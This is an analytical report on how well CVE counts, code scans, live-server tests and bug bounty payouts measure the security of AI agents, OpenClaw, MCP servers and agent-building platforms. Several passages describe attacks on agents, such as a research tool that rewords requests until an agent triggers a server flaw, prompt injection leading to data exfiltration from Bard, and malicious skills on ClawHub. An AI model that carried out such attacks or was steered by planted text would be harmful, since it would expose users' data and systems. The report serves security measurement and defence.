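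An experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides better evidence for the design explanation. They used 229 OpenClaw advisories to write rules for two code-scanning tools, then tested the rules on 217 later advisories. The rules caught 67% of the later flaws with one tool and 75% with the other, while the tools' standard rules caught 22% and 14%. The later flaws must often have resembled the earlier ones, as expected if the same design kept producing the same mistakes. The result isn't conclusive, since researchers may also have found similar flaws by copying one another's methods. The rules also raised many false alarms on current code, and rules that flag a lot of code will catch more real flaws.

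Some risky choices also persisted. When OpenClaw 2.0 came out in August, its new sandbox for untrusted code was off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. Yet the maintainers complain that a study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents was run with the guardrails and sandboxing switched off, and so did not represent normal use.

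OpenClaw's popularity and its design both help explain the surge in CVEs. Popularity best explains the speed, because searching can expose existing flaws quickly. The design helps explain why there were so many flaws to find and why they mattered. How much each contributed is unknown, because nobody has measured the effort spent searching for flaws in OpenClaw and in a comparable product.

The most direct test would be for one team to spend equal time looking for flaws in OpenClaw and in each of several other complete agents, using the same tools and the same definition of a flaw. If the team found about as many flaws in OpenClaw as in the others, popularity would explain most of the difference in their public counts. If it found several times as many, OpenClaw's design would be the more likely cause.

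Overlap between searchers would also help estimate how many flaws the code contains. Suppose two teams search the same code separately and each finds 40 flaws. If 20 of these are the same, the code probably contains about 80 flaws (40 × 40 ÷ 20). If only two are the same, the estimate rises to 800. This assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is never quite true. In Fort's table, the 73 advisories have only 75 credits, so hardly any had more than one discoverer. That suggests many flaws remained, and another 462 advisories did follow by the end of April. However, people who report an already known flaw may receive no credit. The maintainers could show the actual overlap more clearly by publishing how many of the reports they closed were duplicates.

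A later audit is some evidence that serious flaws became rarer. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits, also using AI, confirmed 24 flaws, two of them high severity and none critical. In contrast, ten of the 15 flaws Fort's company found in February were high or critical. The two teams may have rated severity differently, and neither the February post nor the audit summary gives the hours spent searching.

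### The four tests applied to OpenClaw

OpenClaw's CVE count rises before some kinds of harm but not others. The entry for CVE-2026-25253 appeared on 1 February, 18 days before VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited. But the count gave no useful warning about malicious skills, because hundreds were already on ClawHub in early February, when OpenClaw had no more than five CVEs.

Nobody can yet say whether the CVE count predicts harm better than growth in deployment does. Testing this would require regular counts of compromised installations, which do not exist, and a consistent measure of how many people run OpenClaw. The February scans differ too much to provide that measure, and GitHub stars reflect interest in the software rather than use of it.

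The count changes with discovery effort. It more than doubled on 5 March because of a batch of new records for flaws that were mostly public already, and one organised search could add dozens of advisories in a day. Neither event made OpenClaw more dangerous to run, except where attackers got a new idea from an advisory.

The count is also easy to game. Researchers who want recognition have reason to exaggerate, and the maintainers rejected 87% of the reports marked critical. The maintainers can lower the count by interpreting their trust policy more strictly. They have also been moving features out of the core program into plugins, which they say leaves less for attackers to target. That may well be true, but flaws in a plugin can be listed under the plugin's own product name, as the Slack flaw was in September. A search for OpenClaw alone could then show a decline even if most users still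 had the same code installed.

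## MCP servers and agent-building platforms compared by filings, scans and attacks

OpenClaw is a single product, but agents also rely on thousands of small programs that supply them with tools. Because there are so many, researchers can scan a large sample and estimate what share have flaws. Most of these programs follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server offers an agent a set of tools for tasks such as searching a database or reading files. The server provides a written description of each tool, the agent chooses one and supplies the inputs, and the server carries out the request. Some servers run on the user's computer and others on the internet.

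Many companies build agents on platforms such as Langflow and Flowise, where people assemble models, data and tools on screen with little or no code. Attackers have exploited flaws in both, so we can check how much warning the filings gave.

### Counting the CVEs filed against MCP

Published counts of MCP CVEs for 2025 range from 0 to 95. *Q1 2026 MCP CVE Roundup* (Dumbris, 2026) found none before 2026 and nine in the first quarter of that year. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues) counted 95 for 2025. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) confirmed 24 up to February 2026, 17 of them from 2025.

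The count of zero can't be right, because He et al. list three critical flaws in Anthropic's own MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, and all three have 2025 CVE numbers.

The other two counts differ because of their inclusion rules. He et al. searched the CVE list for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" and got 119 records. They removed 11 that were duplicated, reserved or rejected. Of the remaining 108, they excluded 72 in which MCP stood for something else, such as a type of chip packaging, eight that mentioned the protocol only in passing, and four with incomplete or unconfirmed details. Two researchers rechecked 30 of the excluded records and upheld the exclusions. That check could not reveal flaws the search had missed, such as those in an MCP server whose CVE entry never uses either term.

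Girnus and colleagues filtered all 330,239 CVEs in Trend Micro's database by keyword, then used a language model to judge which ones concerned AI and sort them into eight overlapping categories. They counted 95 MCP flaws in 2025, more than two and a half times the 36 records in which He and colleagues found any mention of the protocol, so the stricter academic rules explain only a little of the gap. A language model can recognise an MCP product from other clues, but it can also include products that merely have an MCP feature. It may also have made plain mistakes, since the report lists 102 MCP flaws for 2018 to 2025 but none in 2024, and the seven not from 2025 would have to date from before the protocol existed.

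Press totals are even less precise. CloudTweaks' *MCP Security* (2026) gives over 30 CVEs for January and February 2026, but He and colleagues found seven. Pico (2026), in *MCP Security Vulnerabilities in 2026*, gives more than 40 for January to April, and Forkast's *The Structural Cost of the MCP Security Crisis* still gives "over 40" in early August. Filings are unlikely to have stopped for three months during a record surge, so Forkast's figure was probably out of date. Patch Day Alert's *50 CVEs in 18 months is not a growing pain* takes its count from a catalogue of "known vulnerabilities", which may not all have CVE numbers.

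| Source | Period | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbris | January to March 2026 | 9 | CVEs assigned to MCP |
| He and colleagues | January 2025 to February 2026 | 24 | Confirmed CVEs in MCP servers, clients and development kits |
| Girnus and colleagues | 2025 | 95 | CVEs that a language model classed under MCP servers |
| CloudTweaks | January and February 2026 | over 30 | CVEs "targeting MCP servers" |
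| Pico | January to April 2026 | over 40 | CVEs in development kits, servers and third-party tools |
| Forkast | Up to early August 2026 | over 40 | CVEs "affecting implementations" |
| Patch Day Alert | About 18 months | over 50 | Known vulnerabilities, with or without a CVE |

The dates are also unreliable. Fourteen of the 24 flaws that He and colleagues confirmed are dated January 2025, mainly because their software converted year-only dates to 1 January. A monthly chart of these flaws would show most of them appearing when MCP was two months old.

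The two systematic counts agree more closely on the kinds of flaw. More than 60% of the MCP flaws Trend Micro counted let attackers inject commands or code. Of the 24 flaws in the academic dataset, 11 let attackers run commands or code, and another five gave access to files outside the permitted folder. In 18 of the 24, the program did not check its input properly, which is more useful for someone writing an MCP server to know than either total.

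### Trend Micro's series for all AI software

The MCP figure belongs to a longer series in which Girnus and colleagues found 6,086 AI-related CVEs between 2018 and 2025.

| Year | AI-related CVEs | Change on previous year | Share of all CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 194 | −3% | 0.98% |
| 2021 | 539 | +178% | 2.42% |
| 2022 | 569 | +6% | 2.15% |
| 2023 | 692 | +22% | 2.36% |
| 2024 | 1,583 | +129% | 3.87% |
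| 2025 | 2,130 | +35% | 4.42% |

Girnus and colleagues call the jump in 2021 artificial because it came from Google's audit of TensorFlow, its machine-learning library. Their figures show growth slowing from 891 additional CVEs in 2024 to 547 in 2025, although they describe 2025 as a "sustained acceleration". AI CVEs still grew faster than CVEs overall, which rose 17.9% in 2025.

The series also covers much more than agents. Just over half of the 6,086 entries concern graphics chips and other AI hardware, including Nvidia's drivers. The report's "agentic AI" category, the closest to agents, rose from 74 CVEs in 2024 to 263 in 2025.

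Filings mostly record what researchers found, so they don't show that "attackers are following AI adoption into production", which is how Girnus and colleagues interpret the shift towards application software. The hacking contest Pwn2Own added an AI category in 2025, and Girnus and colleagues expected more findings in 2026 because findings usually surge when researchers turn to a new class of product. Trend Micro also contributes to the count it publishes. Its AI division, TrendAI, credits an in-house flaw-finding system called AESIR with 21 CVEs in AI infrastructure.

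Vulnerability counts from Kaspersky, another security firm, rose far more steeply. According to EngineerIT's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold*, Kaspersky recorded 935 flaws in AI and language-model services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times the number in the last quarter of 2025. That implies about 94 flaws in the earlier quarter, while Trend Micro's total for 2025 averages 533 a quarter. The two firms are counting different things, so combining their series would be misleading.

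Critical flaws in Kaspersky's series rose only about fivefold, to 119, so their share of the total fell by roughly half. More thorough searching would produce that pattern, as it would in the whole CVE list. If Kaspersky includes OpenClaw, the hundreds of CVEs filed against it that spring could also explain much of the rise.

### What a denominator adds

None of these totals gives the chance that a particular MCP server is unsafe, because filings can rise with the number of servers even if the share with flaws stays the same. Estimating that share requires scanning servers chosen regardless of whether anyone has reported a flaw in them.

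In *Hunt Them All*, a study for Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser had AI agents read the public GitHub code of about 19,000 MCP servers, and then narrowed down the results.

| Step | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| An agent running Google's Gemini examines every repository | 17,558 |
| The same model reviews the findings and discards obvious errors | just over 15,000 |
| The researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 |
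| An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the sample | 438 |
| People check what remains | 93 |

Only 4.1% of the sampled findings (93 of 2,287) were exploitable flaws. In more than half of the 438 cases that people reviewed, the model had ignored the context. For example, it flagged that an attacker could change a database through a tool that already let its users change the database. The researchers had also excluded missing authentication, because most MCP servers have none, but the model flagged it anyway in 17% of cases.

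Oliveira and Fiser used the 4.1% to estimate about 770 exploitable flaws, with a range of 600 to 1,650. The upper end allows for the Claude agent having wrongly discarded up to 40% of the real flaws, since nobody checked its 1,849 rejections.

However, they mistakenly multiplied 4.1%, a percentage of findings, by the 19,000 repositories. Multiplying it by the 15,000 findings gives about 610 flaws, and their range becomes roughly 470 to 1,300. Fewer repositories are affected, because some have several flaws. The 93 confirmed flaws came from 68 repositories, which implies at most about 450 affected repositories (68 × 15,000 ÷ 2,287), or 2.3% of the total, before allowing for wrongly discarded flaws. The published range is 3.1% to 8.6%. Forkast then repeated the original range as a number of exploitable "servers", although the study examined code and did not establish how many copies were running.

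Two other scans produced very different rates. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) ran automated code checkers on 222 MCP servers written in Python and found at least one weakness in 191 of them. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traced how data from an agent's request could reach a dangerous operation, then ran the server and kept rewording a request until an agent triggered the flaw. It reported only flaws with a visible effect and confirmed 106 in 39,884 repositories.

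| Scan | What counted as a flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | A checker matches the code to a known type of weakness | 86% of repositories |
| Oliveira and Fiser | A person judges the flaw exploitable | 3.1% to 8.6% of repositories as published, about 2.3% recalculated |
| Sun and colleagues | An agent triggers the flaw with a visible effect | 0.3 flaws per 100 repositories |

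The results differ by a factor of about 300, mainly because the standard of proof differs. VIPER-MCP also looks for only three types of flaw, which don't include SQL injection, the most common type Oliveira and Fiser confirmed. Its miss rate may be higher than the published 7.7% (10 of 130 servers with known flaws), because the tool had already found 67 of those flaws itself. If all ten misses were among the other 63, its miss rate on those was 16%.

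A rate from one scan therefore can't serve as a baseline for another. If Kumar and colleagues' figure had come out a year before Trend Micro's, MCP servers would seem to have become much safer. The number of repositories is also a poor measure of exposure. Oliveira and Fiser began their study partly because they wondered whether there were more MCP servers than people using them.

### One tool and the CVE count

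The scans suggest that many more flaws exist than the CVE list contains. The corrected estimate is about 600 exploitable flaws in public MCP code, which is several times even Trend Micro's count of CVEs for 2025. Filings could therefore keep rising for years as people search existing code.

Sun and colleagues' project shows how quickly this can happen. Their tool took about 15 minutes per server, and 67 of the 106 flaws they found had CVE numbers by the time they published. To test the tool, they had also gathered 146 earlier candidate CVEs from public databases and kept 63 that concerned MCP servers in the programming languages it supports. Their own findings more than doubled this group, to 130.

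The result also depended heavily on the choice of language model. Sun and colleagues repeated the test on the 130 flawed servers, leaving their code unchanged but using different models to write and judge the requests. With GPT-5.4-mini, the tool triggered flaws in 83 to 88 servers. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it triggered flaws in at most two, because the model refused to write the attacks.

A few people can have a similar effect. The software tracker releasealert.dev links 17 CVE entries to one GitHub account, and about 11 of them concern MCP servers. Two of these servers also appear in Sun and colleagues' list with the same types of flaw, so the account may belong to their project.

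According to the 17 entries, attack code is public in every case, and in 13 cases the developer had not responded to the report. These filings may have increased the danger to users as well as the count, if anyone was using the software. Several of the products had reached only version 0.1.0. The developer of one MCP server released a fix but objected to the severity score because the server runs only on the user's own computer and nobody can reach it over a network.

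### Testing servers on the internet

Reading code doesn't show how people configure and run a server. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live MCP servers in July 2026. Padilla gathered up to 4,110 possible addresses at a time from eleven sources, including code-hosting sites, MCP directories and internet scanning services. Padilla sent each address a standard MCP greeting, and 640 different servers replied correctly over four runs. Padilla could fully test 414 of them, using automated probes for nine categories of weakness but no attacks that might have knocked a server offline. After checking the strongest results by hand, Padilla filed 68 advisories through GitHub.

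That is about 16 confirmed flaws per 100 servers tested, far more than the code scans found. The standards differ, so the gap doesn't prove that live servers are worse than the average repository. The 414 servers were also not a random sample, because Padilla tested only those that the eleven sources listed and that answered. They were roughly 2% of the approximately 21,000 MCP addresses that Censys, a scanning company, had found in May.

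Padilla reported that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard system for controlling access. A server without OAuth may still restrict access by requiring a secret key. In the third run, Padilla recorded 106 of 464 servers (23%) as letting anyone use their tools without a credential. Padilla also writes that testing covered only servers with no authentication requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the 23% figure.

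The set of servers also changed while Padilla was measuring it. In four runs over nine days, Padilla confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers. The first run used fewer sources, so part of the early rise came from the method. Of the 464 servers in the third run, 193 (41.6%) did not respond as MCP servers three days later. Some may have been briefly offline, but many were probably experiments that their developers had shut down.

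This turnover affects the choice of denominator. A server that runs for an afternoon and one that runs all year each count as one server, although attackers have far longer to find the second. Counting days online would be fairer, but it would also make the measured risk higher because the most dangerous servers tended to stay up. Of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical in the third run, only nine (22%) were gone three days later. Only a new random sample, tested in the same way, could show whether the share of flawed servers is rising.

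### How much warning two filings gave

Totals may be poor indicators even if individual filings are useful. A CVE entry describes what an attacker needs to exploit a flaw and which versions are affected, and an administrator can act on that information if it arrives in time.

| | Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of flaw | Running code without logging in | Running code with an access token |
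| CVSS score | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| Public disclosure | 17 March 2026 | September 2025 |
| Patch | 17 March 2026, by one account | September 2025 |
| First known attack | 18 March 2026 | 6 April 2026 |
| Public warning | Less than a day | More than six months |

Attackers exploited Langflow faster than organisations typically install patches. SC Media reports that an attacker first stole sensitive data within 25 hours of the flaw's disclosure. Sysdig, the firm that recorded the attacks, put the median time for organisations to install a patch at about 20 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours*. Sources disagree about which version fixed the flaw. The security blog RootShell (2026) states that the fix was in version 1.8.1, released on 17 March, hours before the advisory. A later review by the security firm Expel names version 1.9.0 instead.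 If Expel is right, even administrators who updated immediately may have remained vulnerable.

Flowise users could have protected themselves from CVE-2025-59528 by updating in the half-year before attacks were first detected. SecurityWeek reports that the fix arrived in version 3.0.6, in September 2025. VulnCheck's decoy servers first detected attacks on 6 April 2026, according to a press report on longform.social. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed, since that date comes from only one firm's decoys. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* adds that all the activity came from a single internet address. It also cites VulnCheck's estimate of 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise installations online, but doesn't establish how many still ran a vulnerable version.

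Severity scores would not have helped predict which flaw attackers would use first, because the Flowise flaw scored higher but was exploited after the Langflow one. The delay may be partly because attackers needed an access token for Flowise but no credentials for Langflow.

Langflow's users had an earlier warning of a different kind when CISA added CVE-2025-3248 to its KEV list on 5 May 2025. That flaw reached the same unsafe code-running call by another route. A company that only installed the patch was exposed again ten months later, but taking its Langflow servers off the public internet would have made it much safer from both flaws.

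These two cases can't show how often filings give useful warning, because they are well known only because attackers exploited them. Many other flaws with equally alarming descriptions may never have been exploited. Judging the warnings fairly requires a list of all filings and a record of which of the reported flaws attackers exploited.

### Expel's review of 1,250 AI-related CVEs

Expel, which was tracking more than 1,250 CVEs in products from 50 AI vendors, concluded in a review that 4.2% had evidence of exploitation. That percentage is not comparable to the roughly 1.4% that VulnCheck found across all software, although it is three times as high.

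Expel identified 33 flaws with such evidence, which is 2.6% of 1,250. The published percentage probably refers to the ten products that Expel examined closely, but those had 770 CVEs in total, and 33 out of 770 is 4.3%.

The total of 33 largely reflects how many flaws Expel listed per product, which was the top three for nine products and the top six for Langflow. Listing the top five for each of the nine, if enough flaws qualified, would have raised the total to 51 and the share to 6.6%.

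For the same reason, the figures can't be used to rank the products. Three of Ollama's 30 CVEs are listed (10%), compared with three of 161 (1.9%) for the automation platform n8n. Ollama appears about five times as likely to be attacked only because it has fewer CVEs.

Besides confirmed attacks, Expel also accepts published demonstrations, vendor advisories, news stories and changes in EPSS scores as evidence. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, and an EPSS score forecasts the likelihood of exploitation. One of the three flaws listed for Anthropic's Claude products had an EPSS score below 1%. Expel cites an article as "exploitation confirmation" for an OpenClaw flaw, but the article's headline describes only what the flaw would enable.

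Some of Expel's totals also disagree with each other. It gives LangChain 82 CVEs in one place and 55 in another, and OpenClaw 102 and 96. For LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many models, it gives 35, 8 and 40.

CISA's KEV list has a higher standard for inclusion, and Expel found eleven AI-related flaws on it, the latest from August 2026. Expel's count is also incomplete, because it omits CVE-2025-68613, an n8n flaw that is on CISA's list and that Expel discusses elsewhere in its review. Adding it makes twelve out of 1,250, or about 1%, twice the 0.5% of all CVEs that were on CISA's list at the end of 2024. But six of the twelve are in Langflow, and without Langflow the rate for AI products is about 0.5%, the same as for software in general.

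| Product | CVEs tracked by Expel | Known entries on CISA's KEV list |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | 161 | 1 |
| Langflow | 121 | 6 |
| OpenClaw | 102 | 0 |
| Flowise | 96 | 0 |
| LiteLLM | 35 | 2 |
| Ollama | 30 | 0 |

CVE totals suggest that n8n is more dangerous than Langflow, but CISA's list strongly suggests the opposite. The list isn't a reliable ranking either, because Flowise has no known entry on it even though attackers had exploited three Flowise flaws by April 2026.

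## What bug bounty payouts measure

Bug bounties put a price on each valid flaw, which CVE totals do not, but the total paid reflects the company's decisions as well as the state of its software. The company decides which flaws qualify, how much to pay for each and which researchers to invite. Abdullahi (2026), in *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*, reports that Microsoft paid a record sum to 562 researchers, but because of those decisions, the record may not mean that its software has become more dangerous.

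### Splitting a payout into its parts

A payout total is the product of three numbers:

**total payout = reports submitted × share that earn a reward × average reward**

Sophos' *bug bounties in the mythos era* gives payout figures for one security company. Since December 2017, Sophos has received 7,091 reports and paid a total of $599,695 for 1,343 of them (18.9%), an average of $447 each. If Sophos had set its rewards twice as high, it would have paid twice as much for the same flaws. The number of reports depends on how many people are hunting for flaws and on the programme's scope, meaning the products and types of flaw it will pay for.

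HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other organisations. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) puts payouts at $81 million for the year to June 2025, up 13%. Valid reports rose 7% and the average bounty rose 4%, which together account for most of the increase. HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) gives figures for the following year of $89.1 million in payouts, up another 10%, and 92,194 valid reports. Payment per valid report rose only from about $954 to $966, so most of that year's growth came from an increase in reports.

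Google's payouts grew faster. The figures for researchers and totals below come from Heise, and those for live hacking events come from Google (2025) and Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

| Google's bounties | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total paid | $11.8 million | $17.1 million | +45% |
| Researchers paid | 660 | 747 | +13% |
| Average per researcher | $17,900 | $22,900 | +28% |
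| Paid at live hacking events | about $0.46 million | about $2.95 million | × 6.4 |

At these events, Google brings together invited hackers for a short, intensive search for flaws. If the annual totals include the event rewards, as they appear to, the events account for almost half of the $5.3 million increase. Hackers might have reported some of the flaws anyway through Google's ordinary programmes, but Google decided when the searches took place and, to a large extent, how much effort went into them.

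Google also raised its rewards and widened their scope in 2024. The top reward rose to $250,000 for a Chrome flaw and $300,000 for a flaw in its most important mobile apps. In October, Google opened a programme for its cloud services. By the following March, the programme had identified more than 200 flaws and paid over $500,000. Many of those flaws probably existed before the programme opened.

Cutting bounties can reduce the number of vulnerability reports within weeks. HackerOne examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a programme cut its bounties by at least 20%. In the 12 weeks after each cut, valid reports were 22% lower on average than in the 12 weeks before, and reports of critical flaws were half as frequent. Software is unlikely to become that much safer in three months, so the lower bounties probably explain some of the decline. The comparison may still exaggerate their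 effect, because a company might cut bounties after an unusually expensive run of reports, when the number of reports would have fallen anyway. HackerOne recommends that programmes keep their bounties competitive, which is also in its commercial interest.

### The 540% rise in prompt injection reports

In an October 2025 press release, HackerOne (2025) announced a 540% surge in prompt injection vulnerabilities, a figure that has been widely repeated. Further down, the release explains that the increase was in valid reports of prompt injection. The full report compares the year to June 2025 with the year before. A rise of 540% means 6.4 times as many reports, but neither document gives the number for either year, so it could have gone from 5 to 32 or from 500 to 3,200.

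HackerOne's programmes paid more than $2.1 million for AI flaws that year, according to SecurityBrief. At the platform's average bounty of $1,090, that would pay for about 1,900 reports of AI flaws of all kinds, so valid reports of prompt injection probably numbered in the hundreds.

Several other quantities grew at the same time.

| HackerOne, year to June 2025 | Growth | Multiple of previous year |
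|---|---|---|
| Valid prompt injection reports | 540% | 6.4 |
| Rewards for valid AI reports | 339% | 4.4 |
| Programmes with AI in scope or a valid AI report | 270% | 3.7 |
| All valid AI reports | 210% | 3.1 |
| Share of surveyed researchers who focus on AI | from 9% to 19% | 2.1 |

Per programme, valid AI reports fell by about 16%, while prompt injection reports rose by about 73%. The average reward for a valid AI report rose by around 42%, which gave hunters more reason to look for AI vulnerabilities. The number of programmes is an imperfect denominator, however, because HackerOne includes any programme that received a valid AI report, whether or not it had invited such reports.

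The remaining 73% could mean that AI products had become easier to manipulate. It could also mean that hunters had become better at manipulating them, since 82% of the researchers HackerOne surveyed were developing prompt injection skills.

These reports came from people testing products in the hope of a reward, so their number does not measure how often criminals tried the same thing. Retellings have made the reports sound more alarming by calling them attacks. HackerOne's blog post *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* states that "prompt injection attacks surged 540%", and SecurityBrief also writes of attacks.

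The growth may also have nearly stopped. Valid AI reports rose 222% over two years, according to HackerOne's 2026 report. If they rose 210% in the first year, they rose only about 4% in the second (3.22 ÷ 3.10). But the two figures may not be comparable. The 2026 report highlights categories, such as system prompt leakage, that were absent from the earlier one, so HackerOne may have reclassified old reports.

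Google's average payout per AI report has varied about fifteenfold. In its first year of paying for AI flaws, Google's ordinary programme received more than 150 reports and paid over $55,000, or roughly $370 per report. Google paid about $2,500 each for 35 reports from a live event on language models, and about $5,700 each for more than 70 reports from another event in Tokyo in April 2025. The difference reflects whom Google invited and what it asked them to find more than the danger of its models.

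Heise puts rewards for AI flaws in 2025 at $890,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, published later that year than the Tokyo event, puts all of Google's AI rewards up to then at just over $430,000, although the ordinary programme and the two events had together already paid about $540,000. Google must therefore use more than one definition of an AI reward, so a growth rate calculated from these figures would mean little.

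### curl stops paying

The data-transfer tool curl stopped paying for reports of flaws in the same year that its developers confirmed a record number of them. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, complained throughout 2025 about junk reports written with AI. Reports that year arrived at more than double the rate of earlier years, and the project closed its bounty on 1 February 2026. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, even though curl no longer paid for them, and the developers were confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities. That share was at least as high as in 2024, before the junk reports arrived.

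| Date in 2026 | Change in the rules | Reports and flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Bounty closes | |
| March | Unpaid reports return to HackerOne's platform | Quality improves sharply |
| May | | More than one report a day, 4 to 5 times the 2024 rate |
| June | | 18 flaws published with one release, a record at the time |
| July | No reports accepted | One, by private email, which Stenberg ignored |
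| October | Minor flaws reported in public from the 26th | 22 flaws fixed in one release |
| November | Stricter threshold for a low-severity flaw | 81 flaws confirmed so far in the year |

Curl did not become safer when its bug bounty payouts fell to zero in February, though a chart of payouts would suggest that its problems had ended. A chart of reports would be similarly misleading for July, when the count would drop because the maintainers took the month off from vulnerability reports. They did so because they were exhausted, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

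HackerOne's study of bounty cuts suggests that curl should have received fewer reports after it stopped paying, but easier searching seems to have outweighed the lost reward. Almost every report now involves AI, and hunters can still get credit and a CVE. Closing the bounty may have discouraged people who sent junk hoping for payment, but it probably wasn't the main reason that quality improved. When Stenberg asked other projects, more than two dozen described the same trend, including Firefox, which has its own bounty.

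The flaws were also mostly minor. In May, *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that every vulnerability found in curl in the past few years had been of low or medium severity, and that the last serious one dated from October 2023. The release that followed in October included a flaw rated high. The increase in reports therefore uncovered an important flaw, along with many that few users would ever encounter.

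The share of reports found valid depends on the judges' standards as well as the quality of the reports. In early November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five (11%), all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three were not bugs and one recommended a change that would have introduced the weakness it warned about. Stenberg attributes the low share partly to the scanner's tendency to label bugs as vulnerabilities, but the project had also just raised its threshold for what counts as one, so some of the 36 might have qualified in the spring.

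Other programmes have restricted submissions too. GitHub split its bug bounty into public and private schemes in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October, Google temporarily stopped taking reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty because of a surge in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in widely shared software, also paused. Total payouts can therefore fall because a programme is receiving more reports than it can handle.

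### Paid flaws without a CVE

Payouts also cover many flaws that CVE counts miss. HackerOne has recorded more than 580,000 valid vulnerabilities since it began, while Trend Micro's database contained only 330,239 CVEs from all sources through the end of 2025. Even if every one of those CVEs had come from a separate HackerOne report, more than 40% of HackerOne's vulnerabilities would have no CVE number. The actual share must be much larger, since most CVEs come from elsewhere.

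Many of these flaws exist only on one company's website. For example, a customer might change the account number in a web address and see somebody else's invoices. HackerOne's programmes received 6,016 valid reports of this type of flaw in the year to June 2025 and paid $7.6 million for them. The company can fix such a flaw on its own servers without customers installing anything, so it has little reason to request a CVE.

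A CVE count will also be too low for an agent that a company runs as an online service, and will make it look safer than one like OpenClaw, whose users run the software themselves. Bounty payouts are less affected by this bias. However, companies usually publish only a total, so outsiders can't check which product had the flaws, how serious they were or whether the company fixed them. A company may pay for a report and still leave the flaw unfixed. The number of valid reports still open on HackerOne's platform rose 131% between 2024 and 2026.

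Payout totals understate the number of flaws because some valid reports earn nothing. Dividing HackerOne's $81 million in payouts by its average bounty gives about 74,000 payments, while valid reports numbered 84,900. If that average covers only reports that earned money, about one in eight valid reports earned nothing. Many organisations run disclosure programmes, which accept reports without promising a reward. HackerOne's report links to a programme of this kind for Anthropic.

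### What the rules exclude

The largest gap in bounty data on agents may come from the scope of the programmes. Google's dedicated AI programme offers up to $20,000 for a flaw but excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and alignment issues. This lowers Google's AI total and leaves out much of what makes agents different from other software, so an agent could become far easier to trick without Google paying out more.

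This rule is understandable, because no single patch removes these weaknesses. A hunter who uses planted text to extract private data may still qualify for a reward, because stolen data is a recognisable security failure. Google received one such report, "Hacking Google Bard - From Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration", at one of its earlier events. Bounties are therefore more likely to record prompt injection when it leads to a specific harm.

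Google (2023) also excluded issues it already knew about. This is normal for a bounty, since paying for every repeat report would be expensive, but it biases the total payout downwards. If Google knows about a weakness and can't fix it, hunters may keep finding it for years without being paid, so payouts would fall even though the danger remained.

HackerOne's AI figures have a broader scope than Google's. What HackerOne calls AI safety, such as unethical uses or unreliable output, accounted for 35% of the increase in valid AI reports in 2025. Including model misbehaviour makes the total higher than a count of software flaws alone, though the broader total may better reflect the harms that worry people who deploy agents. A company that switched from Google's definition to HackerOne's would see a sudden rise in AI rewards without any change in its products.

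### What the price of the next flaw could show

The price paid per flaw may be more informative than the total paid out. If a company once received valid reports for $5,000 and now has to offer $20,000, the remaining flaws are probably harder to find. Ozment's suggestion to auction flaws rested on the same idea.

In 2024, submissions to Google's Android and devices programme fell by 8%, while the number of critical and high-severity flaws rose by 2%. Google attributes this to Android's improved security, which it says researchers also mention. But if serious flaws had become much scarcer, one might expect their number to fall. Larger rewards may have persuaded researchers to look for a few serious flaws instead of many minor ones.

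In 2026, Google lowered its Chrome rewards and raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. The top reward is for an attack on the Pixel phone's security chip that needs no action by the user and gives the attacker lasting access. Google was shifting money towards flaws that AI tools have trouble finding. Better tools can make the same flaw easier to find, so lower Chrome rewards aren't evidence that Chrome's code became worse. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google still expected to pay more in total than in 2025, so the total could rise while the average reward fell.

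Competition among hunters affects the price too. A hunter who works for money needs the expected reward to cover the cost of the search:

**minimum reward = cost of searching ÷ (chance of finding a valid flaw × chance of reporting it first)**

Suppose a week of a hunter's time is worth $2,000 and the hunter has a 40% chance of finding a flaw in that week. With no competitors, a reward of $5,000 covers the hunter's time on average. If rivals report half of the same flaws first, the reward has to be $10,000, although the flaws are just as easy to find. Rising rewards could therefore reflect more competition among hunters.

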